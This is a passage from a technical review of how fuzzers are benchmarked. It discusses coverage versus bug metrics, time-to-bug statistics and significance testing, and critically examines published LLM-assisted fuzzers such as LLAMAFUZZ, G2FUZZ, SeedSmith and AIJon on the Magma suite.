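|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Rankings by coverage were more stable on both benchmarks. More surprisingly, ranking fuzzers by coverage predicted which would find the most bugs on the other half of FuzzBench better than ranking them by bugs did (last row). On Magma, which was designed for comparing fuzzers by bugs, the choice of ranking made almost no difference.

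Half a suite gives a noisier ranking than the whole, so these figures understate how reliable the full benchmarks are. Madadi and colleagues mention a standard correction for this but do not apply it. Applying it would raise the bug-based figure to about 0.75 for Magma and 0.54 for FuzzBench.

A stable ranking also isn't necessarily accurate. Ranking fuzzers by inputs run per second would probably give similar orders on both halves too, but it wouldn't show which fuzzers find more bugs. The last row of the table is better evidence for coverage because it compares coverage with bugs directly. Böhme and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, and the newer results give no reason to drop either.

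Neither study included an LLM-assisted fuzzer, and most of the fuzzers tested were related to AFL. If a model helps mainly by triggering bugs in code that the fuzzer already executes, the bug count will rise while coverage barely changes. A model that writes seeds that reach new parts of a program could instead raise coverage while finding few additional bugs. How well coverage predicts bugs may therefore be different for LLM-assisted fuzzers.

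### Unique bugs

Counting distinct bugs comes closest to measuring what people want from a fuzzer. But "unique bugs" can mean either the average number found per trial or the total found across all trials, and the two counts can rank the same fuzzers in opposite orders.

Suppose one tool finds the same five bugs in each of ten trials, so its average and its total are both five. Another tool finds only three bugs per trial, but a different set each time, for a total of twelve. The first tool is better for a developer who fuzzes for one night before a release, and the second for someone who keeps many machines running for months.

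Over all the cxxfilt trials, AFL and AFLFast found nine bugs, but no single trial found more than eight. A total over all trials also grows with the number of trials, so a tool run ten times has an advantage over one run five times. A bug found in one lucky trial adds as much to the total as a bug found in all ten.

Two tools with the same bug count may have found different bugs. Judging by the published times, AFL++ and FairFuzz each triggered 23 bugs in Magma's original 24-hour experiments, and 22 of those were the same. Only AFL++ triggered AAH013, an out-of-bounds read in the TIFF library, and only FairFuzz triggered MAE115, the slow OpenSSL bug.

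The difference is larger for the two fuzzers with the highest totals. MOPT-AFL, a version of AFL that adjusts its choice of mutations as it runs, triggered 37 bugs, and honggfuzz triggered 33. Honggfuzz triggered six bugs that MOPT-AFL missed, and together they triggered all 43 bugs that any of the seven fuzzers did. Adding any one of the other five to MOPT-AFL would gain at most one bug. The totals alone don't show which bugs the fuzzers have in common, which is a good reason to publish the list of bugs as well.

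The list also shows that all seven fuzzers triggered the same 15 bugs at least once, so those 15 don't affect their ranking by total count. A new tool that triggers 20 bugs has probably found little more than the easy ones, though the 20 may include one that no earlier tool had triggered.

The choice of bugs in the suite can also favour particular tools. Böhme and colleagues point out that a fuzzer that helped find some of the bugs will look better than it is when tested on them again, while one that is good at finding undiscovered bugs will look worse than it is. They therefore suggest identifying the bugs after the trials, as they did, but this takes a lot of work, and nobody then knows how many bugs the fuzzers missed.

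### Time to bug

If two fuzzers both trigger a bug within 24 hours, the bug adds one to each fuzzer's count, even if one takes a minute and the other takes all day. Measuring the time to each bug captures this difference, but researchers then have to decide how to handle trials that never triggered the bug.

Averaging the time to bug over only the trials that found the bug can make a worse tool look better. Suppose one tool finds a bug in three of ten 24-hour trials, at hours 4, 10 and 20, for an average of 11.3 hours. A second tool finds it in all ten trials, three times at the same hours as the first tool and seven times at hour 22. The second tool is better, but its average is 18.8 hours.

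Hazimeh and colleagues instead use a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which doctors use to describe how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. Here the bug "survives" for as long as the fuzzer has not found it. The estimator gives the chance that the bug is still unfound at each moment:

- Until hour 4 no trial has found the bug, so the chance is 1.
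- At hour 4, one of the ten trials finds it. The chance falls to 9/10, or 0.9.
- At hour 10, one of the remaining nine finds it. The chance falls to 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8.
- At hour 20, one of the remaining eight finds it. The chance falls to 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7.

The curve then stays at 0.7 until the trials end. It includes all seven failures, and plotting it doesn't require assuming when those trials would have found the bug if they had continued.

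In this example, counting the unsuccessful trials would give the same numbers. The multiplication matters when a trial ends early, because that trial counts only for the time it ran. If a machine had broken down at hour 12 during one of the unsuccessful trials, only seven trials would have been running when one of them found the bug at hour 20. The chance that the bug was still unfound would then have fallen to 0.8 × 6/7, or about 0.69.

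Magma's researchers draw separate curves for reaching and triggering a bug. Every fuzzer reached bug AAH018 but none triggered it, so its curves for reaching fall, while its curve for triggering stays at 1 all day.

A curve is harder to put in a table than a number, so people often reduce it to an average. One way is to count each failure as 24 hours, which in the example gives (4 + 10 + 20 + 7 × 24) / 10 = 20.2 hours. This is much less misleading than 11.3. Magma's published averages are consistent with this method, because a fuzzer that never triggered a bug has a time of exactly 24 hours. The 20.6 hours for MAE115 therefore includes failures, among them all ten trials of AFL++.

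The true average must be longer, since a trial that failed after 24 hours would have needed longer to succeed. In the seven-day experiments, the average time to trigger MAE115 was 70 hours. The bug and the fuzzers were the same, but each failure counted as 168 hours instead of 24. These averages are comparable only when the trials are the same length.

HexHive's sample report for Magma also estimates how long a fuzzer would need to find a bug if it kept running. It fits the times to an exponential distribution, which assumes that the chance of finding the bug in the next hour never changes. A common way to fit this distribution is to divide the total fuzzing time by the number of successes. In the example, that is 202 hours divided by 3, or about 67 hours.

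This estimate extends well beyond the 24 hours observed, and the assumption behind it is doubtful for a coverage-guided fuzzer. Such a fuzzer builds on its earlier inputs, so its chances of finding a bug can improve suddenly when it gets past a difficult check, or stop improving when it gets stuck. The Kaplan-Meier curve does not need the assumption, but it can't be used to estimate what happens after 24 hours.

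Which tool is ahead can also depend on how long the test runs. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast on nm, starting from three sample files, and counted crashes. After six hours, the median was zero for AFL and four for AFLFast. After 24 hours, it was 14 for AFL and eight for AFLFast. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who stopped at six hours would have had statistical support for the opposite ranking to the one at 24 hours.

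### Telling a difference from chance

Because trials vary, one tool can have a higher average than another by luck. Researchers mostly check for this with the Mann-Whitney test. Fuzzing results often don't follow a bell curve, and the test doesn't require them to because it uses only their order.

Here is an invented example. Two tools run on the same target for five trials each and find these numbers of bugs:

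- Tool A: 5, 5, 6, 6, 7
- Tool B: 4, 5, 5, 6, 6

Tool A averages 5.8 bugs per trial and tool B 5.2. Comparing each of A's trials with each of B's shows how consistently A does better. A finds more bugs in 13 of the 25 pairs, the same number in eight, and fewer in four. Counting each tie as half a win, A scores 13 + 8/2 = 17 out of 25, or 0.68.

The Vargha-Delaney effect size is the chance that a random trial of tool A beats a random trial of tool B, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, 1 means A always wins, and 0 means B always wins.

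The Mann-Whitney test uses the same 17 to calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a result at least this far from an even 12.5. If the tools were equally good, all 252 ways of dividing the ten results into two groups of five would be equally likely. In 122 of them, one group beats the other by at least as much as A beats B here, so the p-value is 122/252, or 0.48, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

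With five trials per tool, the difference isn't significant, but this doesn't show that the tools are equally good. If each tool had 20 trials with results in the same proportions, the p-value would fall to about 0.04 and the effect size would still be 0.68. The effect size estimates how consistently one tool beats the other, while the p-value also depends on the number of trials.

With very few trials, the test cannot give a significant result. Schloegel and colleagues illustrate this with two invented fuzzers that run three trials each. One covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 branches and the other 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The second is obviously better, but the test ignores the size of the gap. There are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups completely, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/20, or 0.1. The researchers recommend ten or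 more trials. Of the 150 papers they reviewed, 94 used no statistical test, and only 15 reported the Vargha-Delaney effect size.

Even 30 trials may not settle a comparison. On gif2png, a small image converter, Klees and colleagues measured a median of 51 crashes for AFLFast and 39 for AFL, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bug counts may need more trials than crash counts because the numbers are small and the tools often tie.

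The effect size doesn't measure how many more bugs A finds than B. If B finds five bugs in every trial, the value is 1 whether A finds six or 50 each time, so readers also need the actual numbers of bugs.

Hazimeh and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test to compare every pair of their seven fuzzers on each of Magma's seven original programs. AFL, AFLFast, AFL++ and SymCC-AFL (AFL with a solver for the conditions in a program) had slightly different averages but were mostly statistically indistinguishable. One exception was that AFL++ did significantly better on the TIFF library. Honggfuzz and MOPT-AFL significantly outperformed all the others on three of the seven programs.

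Comparing every pair of seven fuzzers on each of seven programs takes 147 comparisons, 21 per program. At a threshold of 0.05, up to about seven would be expected on average to be significant by chance, even if all the fuzzers were equally good. A consistent pattern, like honggfuzz's lead on several programs, is therefore more convincing than one significant result on one program.

Researchers who test a tool with model-written harnesses also have to have the model write new harnesses for each trial, because most of the variation that Lyu and colleagues measured came from this step.

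None of these tests accounts for the choice of programs. A significant result on the PNG library means only that the same tool would probably win there again. When Madadi and colleagues ranked fuzzers by bugs on one of Magma's harnesses and then on another, the two rankings correlated at just 0.18 on average. More trials on the same harness can't fix that. Böhme and colleagues recommend at least ten programs, each with at least ten trials and preferably 20.

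## What have LLM-assisted fuzzers scored on Magma?

In published comparisons, adding a language model to a fuzzer has changed the number of Magma bugs it triggers by only a few, and not always upwards. Some reported speed gains are large, but the largest come from tools that are given each bug's location in advance. The newest model in any of these comparisons came out in May 2025, so the scores don't measure what current AI can do.

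### A model that mutates inputs

*LLAMAFUZZ* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to AFL++ as a second source of mutations. The model is the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. The paper first appeared in 2024, and its final version came out in April 2026.

Random mutation often breaks a structured file. In one of the paper's examples, AFL changed the first byte of a PNG image's fixed signature, which made the file invalid. The researchers wanted a model that would change a file's contents but keep the file valid. For each target, they fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 2 on about 10,000 pairs. Each pair was an input and a mutated version that had been useful in earlier fuzzing because it took a new path, ran some code a different number of times or crashed the program. They converted binary files to text for the model,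 with two characters for each byte.

During a trial, the model runs on a graphics processor and puts the inputs it generates in a queue. The fuzzer takes an input from this queue whenever there is one and otherwise uses AFL++'s own mutations, so it never waits for the model.

LLAMAFUZZ triggered 47 different bugs on Magma 1.2 over ten 24-hour trials, compared with 46 for AFL++, 42 for MOPT-AFL, 37 for honggfuzz and 31 for FairFuzz. LLAMAFUZZ averaged 41 bugs per trial.

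LLAMAFUZZ and AFL++ both triggered 43 of the bugs. LLAMAFUZZ triggered four more that AFL++ missed, and AFL++ triggered three that LLAMAFUZZ missed, so the two together found 50. Only LLAMAFUZZ triggered three of the four that AFL++ missed: SQL003 in the database SQLite, and XML002 and XML006 in the XML library. At least one of MOPT-AFL, honggfuzz and FairFuzz must have triggered the fourth.

Zhang, Rong and colleagues take XML006, a stack buffer overflow, as evidence that random mutation alone was insufficient and that the fuzzer had to take the file's structure into account. One bug is weak evidence for that, and it may have been found in a single lucky trial. A conventional fuzzer can find SQL003, at least. In the *SeedSmith* experiments, AFLRun, a directed fuzzer that users point at a chosen piece of code, triggered SQL003 from ordinary seeds in 17.3 hours on average. AFL++ missed it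 there too.

The speed comparison favours LLAMAFUZZ more clearly. It triggered 29 of the 43 shared bugs sooner than AFL++, and the paper describes the times for the other 14 as similar. If the two tools were equally fast, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes the 43 bugs are independent, but bugs in the same program are not, because an input that gets past one difficult check can bring the fuzzer closer to several of them.

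LLAMAFUZZ is an extension of AFL++, so the researchers attribute any improvement over AFL++ to the model. But LLAMAFUZZ also adds training pairs from past fuzzing, a graphics processor and a rule that the model's inputs run first, and the Magma experiment tests all of these together. The other three fuzzers differ from LLAMAFUZZ in many more ways. LLAMAFUZZ beat them by 5, 10 and 16 bugs, but AFL++ without a model beat them by 4, 9 and 15.

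The researchers also measured branch coverage on 15 targets outside Magma, where some gains were large. Average coverage rose 55% on a harness for nm, from 9,017 branches to 13,969, but only from 385 to 387 on one for the compression library zlib. The researchers write that the improvement was statistically significant on 11 of the 15 targets, but their table has only nine p-values below 0.05. The table labels the effect size as large for 11 targets, so they may have reported that count by mistake.

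The paper also uses unusual thresholds for effect size. It calls a Vargha-Delaney value medium if it is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.8, although 0.5 means no difference. The usual thresholds are 0.56 for a small effect, 0.64 for medium and 0.71 for large. The table labels three targets as medium, with values of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.57, but by the usual thresholds two of these are negligible and one is small. Their p-values are all above 0.7. On one of the three, the video decoder OpenH264, LLAMAFUZZ covered slightly fewer branches than AFL++ on average.

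The 11 large effects also count as large by the usual thresholds, though some reflect tiny gains. On one harness for the video library libavc, the effect size was 1, the highest possible, but average coverage rose by only 0.35%.

### A model that writes input generators

A separate team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators*, built G2FUZZ, which also extends AFL++. Its model writes programs that create files. A run goes like this:

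1. The user names a file format, such as TIFF.
2. The model lists features that files in this format can have, such as a type of compression.
3. For each feature, the model writes a short Python program that creates a file with that feature. If the program fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
4. AFL++ uses the files as additional seeds and mutates them in the usual way.
5. When AFL++ stops finding new paths, the model changes one of the programs, for instance by adding a second feature, and the new files join the queue.

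This works well for formats like images and PDF, because Python libraries for creating such files already exist and their documentation was probably in the model's training data. A 24-hour run with GPT-3.5 cost less than 20 cents, because the fuzzer calls the model only at the start and when progress stalls.

On Magma, the team compared G2FUZZ with AFL++, MOPT, AFLFast, libFuzzer and Entropic. They left out programs that read text. They also left out OpenSSL because its seed files have no extensions to identify their format. That left six harnesses for three libraries. For each harness, the table shows how many bugs G2FUZZ and the best of the other fuzzers triggered over five trials.

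| Harness | Input | G2FUZZ | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| libpng_read_fuzzer | PNG | 3 | 3 |
| tiff_read_rgba_fuzzer | TIFF | 5 | 5 |
| tiffcp | TIFF | 7 | 6 |
| pdf_fuzzer | PDF | 5 | 5 |
| pdftoppm | PDF | 6 | 6 |
| pdfimages | PDF | 6 | 5 |

According to the paper, G2FUZZ found the most bugs in all the programs, but this is true only if ties count. It beat the best rival by one bug on two harnesses and tied with it on the other four. The best rival varied by harness. Against the strongest single rival, G2FUZZ led by one bug on three harnesses and tied on three. Any of these leads could come from one successful trial out of five, and the paper gives no significance test for them. The harness counts can't be added up to get a total, because two harnesses for the same library can trigger the same bug.

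The design separates the model's contribution fairly well. G2FUZZ and the versions of AFL++ it was tested against came from the same code, and all of them used RedQueen, a technique for working out which values a program compares its input with. They differed in the generated files and the time spent producing them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also ran G2FUZZ on current versions of several programs outside Magma, with no planted bugs. It found ten bugs, and the best rival, AFL++ with RedQueen, found five. The two fuzzers tied at five bugs each across an MP3 tool, a PDF converter and a program that extracts audio from MP4 files. G2FUZZ's other five bugs were all in two related programs that extract video from MP4 files, where AFL++ found none. Three of those five now have CVE numbers. The team counted two crashes as different bugs if the top three functions in the sanitizer's report differed.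 Such counts can be wrong, as the cxxfilt experiment by Klees and colleagues showed, but the CVE numbers make it unlikely that all five are duplicates of one bug.

### Models that supply the seeds

Magma comes with a set of seeds for every target, which may be one reason why G2FUZZ gained so little on it. Wen, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *SeedAIchemy*, measured how much these seeds matter. They ran AFL++ on all nine programs in Magma 1.2, with ten 24-hour trials for each of four sets of seeds:

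- one file, picked at random from Magma's own seeds
- files from the first part of G2FUZZ, in which the model writes one generator per feature
- files that SeedAIchemy collected from the internet
- Magma's own seeds, which people had selected by hand

SeedAIchemy uses GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but only to write search queries. For image files, a query might be for photographs with embedded location data. The tool then downloads the files it finds on the web, in code repositories and in public bug trackers, and keeps a smaller set that covers the same code.

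| Seeds | Bugs reached | Bugs triggered | Coverage relative to Magma's seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file | 44.5 | 19.9 | 0.68 |
| G2FUZZ (first part) | 55.8 | 25.1 | 0.76 |
| SeedAIchemy | 75.9 | 33.9 | 0.91 |
| Magma's own | 76.7 | 35.3 | 1.00 |

The bug counts are averages per trial. AFL++ triggered 15 more bugs with Magma's seeds than with a single file. LLAMAFUZZ and G2FUZZ, which add a model to AFL++, changed the count by much less.

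The low score for G2FUZZ's files doesn't contradict the G2FUZZ paper, where the tool added its own files to Magma's seeds. Wen and colleagues replaced Magma's seeds with the generated files, and they left out the second half of G2FUZZ, which changes the generators when fuzzing stalls. In their experiment, files from these simple generators worked better as seeds than a single file but much worse than a good collection.

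SeedAIchemy's seeds triggered slightly fewer bugs than Magma's, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.47). But the test compared only nine pairs of averages, one per program, so it could easily have missed a small difference. The result is still useful to a developer who has no seeds, because building a set cost about six cents in model fees.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to a language model. One of SeedAIchemy's five search methods does not use a model, and Wen and colleagues did not test the methods separately. They also didn't compare the model's queries with a fixed list of searches that a person might type. Files from the internet may also include some that triggered Magma's bugs in the past. The researchers tried to limit this by removing any file that immediately crashed the target.

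*SeedSmith* creates seeds for one particular bug at a time. The user names the function where the crash should happen. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 searches the source code to find out how an input could get from the harness to that function and what would make the program fail there. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes Python scripts that create the seeds. The system runs each seed on the target. If there is no crash, it gives the model the result to revise the script, for up to ten rounds.

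The team tested SeedSmith on 23 Magma bugs from eight programs, using four fuzzers and ten 24-hour trials for each configuration. They chose bugs that two earlier evaluations of directed fuzzers had both used. Together, the four fuzzers triggered 20 of the 23 bugs with the default seeds, and 22 when SeedSmith's seeds were added.

One of the two additional bugs, PDF011, is a clear success because SeedSmith's own seed triggered it before any fuzzing. AFLRun triggered the other, SQL013, after 23.25 hours on average, which was not significantly better than never triggering it (p = 0.18). For AFL++ alone, the count rose from 17 to 19, with three bugs gained and one lost.

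SeedSmith's headline result is that AFL++ triggered the bugs 11.5 times as fast with SeedSmith's seeds as with the default seeds, using the geometric mean. Most of this speed-up comes from five bugs that SeedSmith's seeds triggered without any mutation. The researchers count each of these bugs as taking one second, which leaves out about 11 minutes of preparation per bug. AFL++ with default seeds never triggered one of them, PDF011, in 24 hours, so that bug counts as a speed-up of 86,400. If we leave out the five bugs and recalculate from the published times, the average speed-up is less than 1.2.

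SeedSmith's seeds did little for most of the bugs but triggered five without any help from the fuzzer. In those five cases, SeedSmith worked more like an agent that reads code and writes a test. Comparing the same fuzzer with and without the new seeds isolates their effect well. But SeedSmith had the name of the faulty function, which someone looking for unknown bugs doesn't have, so the experiment measures how well SeedSmith can trigger a bug whose location is known.

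### Models that change the feedback

A model can also help by changing the feedback the fuzzer gets from each run. In *Locus* (2025), an agent writes conditions that must hold before a given bug can occur and inserts them into the program. A run that violates one of them can stop early. The system uses a compiler and a program-analysis method called symbolic execution to check that the conditions don't rule out any input that would trigger the bug.

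*Locus* reports speed-ups on Magma of 70.3 times on average for directed fuzzers and 15.3 times for AFL++. *SeedSmith* lists times for eight bugs, and AFL++ was faster with Locus than without it on only three of them. On TIF014, a bug in the TIFF library, AFL++ took 12.9 hours with Locus and 3.3 hours without. SeedSmith's developers were testing a rival tool, and their machines or settings may have suited Locus badly. Still, because the two comparisons disagree so widely, the 15.3-fold figure needs an independent repeat before anyone relies on it.

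The most informative negative result comes from *AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which automates an older technique called IJON. In IJON, an expert adds lines called annotations to a program to give the fuzzer information beyond coverage. Suppose a program moves a player through a maze. A fuzzer soon executes the code for moving in each direction, and after that, coverage is the same whether the player is at the entrance or one step from the exit. If an annotation reports the player's position, the fuzzer can keep any input that reaches a new square.

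In AIJon, GPT-4.1 writes the annotations and OpenAI's o3 reviews them. The researchers first tried GPT-4.1 on *Super Mario Bros.*, which IJON's inventors had used as a test. Fuzzers finished 18 levels about as quickly with GPT-4.1's annotations as with the experts'.

For Magma, the researchers gave the models the patches that plant the bugs. These patches contain the canaries, so the models had each bug's location and the condition that triggers it. AIJon used two processor cores, one for the annotated program and one for ordinary AFL++, while the baseline ran AFL++ on two cores. Each ran for ten 24-hour trials, and the comparison covered the 72 bugs that AFL++ had reached in an earlier run.

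AIJon did no better than its baseline, AFL++, even though it had information that nobody would have in a real search. AFL++ triggered 38 bugs. AIJon triggered 34 of those and no others, and it was faster than AFL++ on 16 and slower on 18.

To check whether the models had written poor annotations, the researchers annotated the same 72 bugs themselves. With these annotations, the fuzzer triggered 37 bugs, still one fewer than plain AFL++. It found two that AFL++ missed but failed to trigger three that AFL++ did. The models' annotations may have been slightly worse than the human ones, but the technique itself seems to be the main problem.

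Magma's counts of how often inputs reached each bug suggest an explanation. An annotation makes the fuzzer keep many more inputs that execute the annotated code, which leaves less time for other code. AFL++ reached XML003, a bug in the XML library, almost 7 million times in an average trial and triggered it. With the human annotations, the fuzzer reached it about 400,000 times and never triggered it, and spent more of its effort on XML012 in the same library. In OpenSSL, the annotated version reached SSL016 more than a billion times, compared with 18 million for AFL++. It reached SSL009, another OpenSSL bug, about half as often as AFL++ and took longer to trigger it. The fuzzer also keeps returning to a bug after triggering it. It first triggered TIF012 after reaching it about 4 million times, but had reached it 64 million times by the end of the day.

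If competition between annotations were the only problem, annotating one bug at a time should help. Vadayath and colleagues tried this with 15 bugs in SQLite. With the models' annotations, the fuzzer found two previously missed bugs, SQL003 and SQL013, but took longer to find three others. With the human annotations, it gained one bug and lost another. SQL003 and SQL013 were each found in fewer than half of the trials, and the researchers think chance may explain whether they were found. The main result, a gap of four bugs between two totals over ten trials, could also be partly luck.

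The AFL++ baseline varies from paper to paper. AFL++ triggered 46 bugs in the LLAMAFUZZ experiments and 38 in the AIJon experiments, both times on Magma 1.2 over ten 24-hour trials. Part of the gap arose because AFL++ found no new inputs for the audio library libsndfile in the AIJon experiments, so it could not reach any of the 18 bugs there. The researchers also used different versions of AFL++ and different hardware. The gap of eight bugs is larger than the gains these papers report from adding a model to AFL++, so AIJon's 34 bugs can't be compared directly with LLAMAFUZZ's 47.

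A null result can also come from a target that leaves no room for improvement. Yao (2026), in *FuzzPilot*, tested a tool that uses a model to generate new mutation strategies when AFL++ stops making progress, and adopts a strategy only if a short trial run shows a benefit. The target was cJSON, a small text-parsing library that isn't part of Magma. The tool tried 20 of the model's strategies and adopted none. Plain AFL++ had already reached the highest coverage available in about 42 minutes, so even a very good strategy would have shown no benefit. Magma's bugs leave more room for improvement, except on targets where AFL++ already triggers every bug that can be triggered.

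### How old the models are

The models in these experiments are far weaker than those of late 2026. The LLAMAFUZZ paper of April 2026 tests Llama 2, which dates from 2023. GPT-3.5, which G2FUZZ used in some runs, is older still. GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in the spring of 2025. There appears to be no published Magma result for a frontier model released after Claude Sonnet 4.

LLAMAFUZZ's experiments suggest that the choice of model affects how much code the fuzzer covers. On three programs outside Magma, Zhang, Rong and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with three newer models of similar size, and coverage rose every time. On the nm harness, coverage rose from 13,958 branches with Llama 2 to 15,041 with Qwen2. Newer models also needed less fine-tuning. On a harness for JPEG 2000 images, Llama 3 without fine-tuning covered 3,761 branches, about as many as Llama 2 with it. All of these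 models were small, and the researchers did not repeat the Magma experiment with the newer ones.

Researchers have tested newer models than those in the Magma comparisons, but on other suites. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) has 77 challenges. In each one, a model gets a harness and tries to produce inputs that crash the program. It scores for every distinct crash, up to a total of 579 across the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the program in 60 challenges and scored 196, Sonnet 4.6 scored 156 and Haiku 4.5 scored 58. These scores can't be converted into a number of Magma bugs because the programs and scoring are different, but they do show a more than threefold difference between models on the same challenges.

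## Did the tools get equal time, hardware and starting inputs?

In ten 24-hour trials each, LLAMAFUZZ triggered 47 Magma bugs and AFL++ triggered 46. But LLAMAFUZZ also used a graphics processor, and its developers had spent about six hours per target training its model before the trials. With scores this close, a difference in set-up could decide which tool comes first.

To learn whether a new feature helps, researchers need to compare two tools that differ only in that feature. In comparisons of fuzzers, the tools often differ in other ways too. One may have more computing power during the trial, get more preparation beforehand, run in a newer or better-configured version, or start from better seed inputs.

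### Hours, money and executions

Giving each tool 24 hours is fair only if the hardware is the same. AIJon, the tool that annotates programs, used two processor cores, so its developers gave plain AFL++ two as well. A graphics processor is harder to match because AFL++ can't use one. The closest equivalent is to give AFL++ as many ordinary cores as the same money would buy. Zhang, Rong and colleagues report no such trial for LLAMAFUZZ.

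Suppose a core costs 5 cents an hour and a graphics processor $1.20 (both prices are invented). A 24-hour trial costs $1.20 with one core and $30 with a core and a graphics processor. For $30, AFL++ could run on 25 cores. It wouldn't find 25 times as many bugs, because the copies would repeat much of each other's work, but it might well find two more. In the original Magma experiments, seven fuzzers together triggered 43 bugs in a day and 49 in a week. LLAMAFUZZ could therefore find more bugs than AFL++ in the same number of hours but fewer for the same money.

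Some researchers instead give each tool the same number of executions, which favours slow tools. Yao measured about 13,000 executions a second for each AFL++ process on the text parser cJSON. A fuzzer that waited a tenth of a second for a model before each execution would manage at most ten a second. If both tools were given the same number of executions, the slower one would run for about 1,300 times as long as AFL++.

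EcoFuzz, a version of AFL that chooses differently which input to mutate next, found more paths than its rivals in the same number of executions. Schloegel and colleagues reran it on three programs, giving it the same amount of time as AFL and AFLFast. It covered fewer branches than both on two programs and about as many as AFLFast on the third. Schloegel's team also counted branches instead of paths, so the change from equal executions to equal time may not explain the whole difference in results. EcoFuzz's developers replied that they had aimed for more paths per execution, and agreed that their tool may cover fewer branches on some programs.

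The price of the model matters too. On UNIFUZZ, another collection of test programs, G2FUZZ found 143 bugs with GPT-4 and 132 with GPT-3.5 in the same time. But Zhang, Li and colleagues put the model fees for a day of fuzzing at up to $13 with GPT-4 and less than 20 cents with GPT-3.5. The fees for one GPT-4 run would pay for dozens of GPT-3.5 runs, which together would probably find more bugs than the GPT-4 run, though each would also need a machine.

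Park and Yun compared versions of their bug-finding agent at equal cost, about $1,000 each. One version produced three correct bug reports with the model set to high effort and four at medium effort. The budget covered only 62 starting points at high effort, compared with 92 at medium, so high effort did slightly better per starting point (4.8% against 4.3%). One more report could reverse either result, so these numbers don't show which setting is better, only that the answer can depend on the budget.

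The right budget depends on the user. A developer whose only server is idle overnight cares about hours on that server, while a company that rents machines cares about cost. Since prices change, researchers should list the hours, hardware and model usage separately so that readers can work out the current cost.

### Preparation before the clock starts

Zhang, Rong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an A100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor. Fine-tuning took six hours per target, a quarter of the length of a trial, and would come to about 126 hours for the 21 Magma targets they list. The training examples came from earlier fuzzing, which had also used machine time to find useful inputs.

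In a 24-hour comparison, a fair control would run AFL++ for 30 hours to account for the six extra hours, or let it start with the inputs from the training data. Those six hours would hardly matter to a developer who fuzzes one program for a year.

The researchers gave AFL++ the training inputs, with redundant ones removed, to check whether the model was merely repeating its training examples. They did this only outside Magma and measured only branch coverage. The table shows six of the nine harnesses.

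| Harness | AFL++ | AFL++ with training inputs | LLAMAFUZZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm | 9,017 | 10,983 | 13,969 |
| objcopy | 12,494 | 13,575 | 22,118 |
| readelf | 4,437 | 5,789 | 6,552 |
| bloaty | 5,722 | 5,918 | 5,972 |
| freetype2 | 9,978 | 10,838 | 10,521 |
| kamailio (messages) | 2,692 | 2,521 | 3,743 |

Starting AFL++ with the model's training inputs gave it 40% of LLAMAFUZZ's gain on nm and 64% on readelf. With these inputs, AFL++ beat LLAMAFUZZ on the font library freetype2 (p = 0.01). LLAMAFUZZ covered more branches on the other eight harnesses, though its lead on bloaty could be due to chance. The model therefore did more than replay its training data, but a comparison with ordinary AFL++ overstates its contribution. The researchers did not run this control on Magma, where one extra bug found because of the training inputs would explain LLAMAFUZZ's whole lead.

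Much of LLAMAFUZZ's gain also depended on fine-tuning. Without it, the tool covered 10,247 branches on nm, and its gain over AFL++ there was about a quarter of what it achieved with fine-tuning.

G2FUZZ needed much less preparation. FuzzBench runs its trials without an internet connection, so Zhang, Li and colleagues had to run the model in advance. This took between 163 and 925 seconds per program, at most about 1% of a 23-hour trial. They found that an extra 15 minutes did not affect median coverage after 23 hours. They also had the model generate three separate sets of files and ran a full experiment with each. G2FUZZ had the best average rank every time, so its lead didn't depend on one particular set.

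### The baseline's version and settings

FuzzJIT looks for bugs in the compilers inside JavaScript engines. Its developers reported that it covered 16% to 33% more code than Fuzzilli, the fuzzer it is based on. When Schloegel and colleagues reran both tools, FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less. The developers had also reported that more than 90% of FuzzJIT's test programs ran without an uncaught error, compared with about 64% of Fuzzilli's. In the rerun, both tools' rates were between 63% and 68%, and Fuzzilli's was higher on every engine.

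Schloegel and colleagues found no certain explanation, and FuzzJIT's developers did not answer their request for help. Schloegel's team suspects that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli, while FuzzJIT was built on a more recent one. If so, FuzzJIT got credit for improvements that others had made to Fuzzilli.

Even a comparison with an up-to-date baseline may not show which part of a new tool helps. DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide which mutations a fuzzer should apply. Its developers reported the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs in six-hour trials. In 24-hour trials, Schloegel and colleagues found it clearly ahead on only four of 18, and they could not reproduce the six-hour results either. They then replaced the evolutionary algorithm with random choices that changed at regular intervals. This made no significant difference, so any gain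 may come from varying the mutations during the run.

Yao's FuzzPilot may be a similar case. Coverage stalled for a median of 1,384 seconds with FuzzPilot and 2,532 seconds with plain AFL++. With five trials each, the difference was not significant (p = 0.42). Even if the difference is real, the model's mutation strategies can't have caused it, because FuzzPilot rejected all of them. Yao suspects the cause is the part of the tool that detects a stall, takes a snapshot of the inputs and restarts the fuzzer. To isolate a model's contribution, researchers could keep the rest of the tool and replace the model with something simple, such as a program that makes random changes but keeps the file valid.

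A tool's settings can matter as much as its version. On UNIFUZZ, AFL++ found 111 bugs with its RedQueen technique switched on and between 66 and 70 in three other common configurations. G2FUZZ with GPT-4 also used RedQueen and found 143. Zhang, Li and colleagues included all four AFL++ configurations, so readers can see that G2FUZZ beat the best one by 32 bugs. If they had left out the RedQueen configuration, G2FUZZ would have seemed to find twice as many bugs as AFL++.

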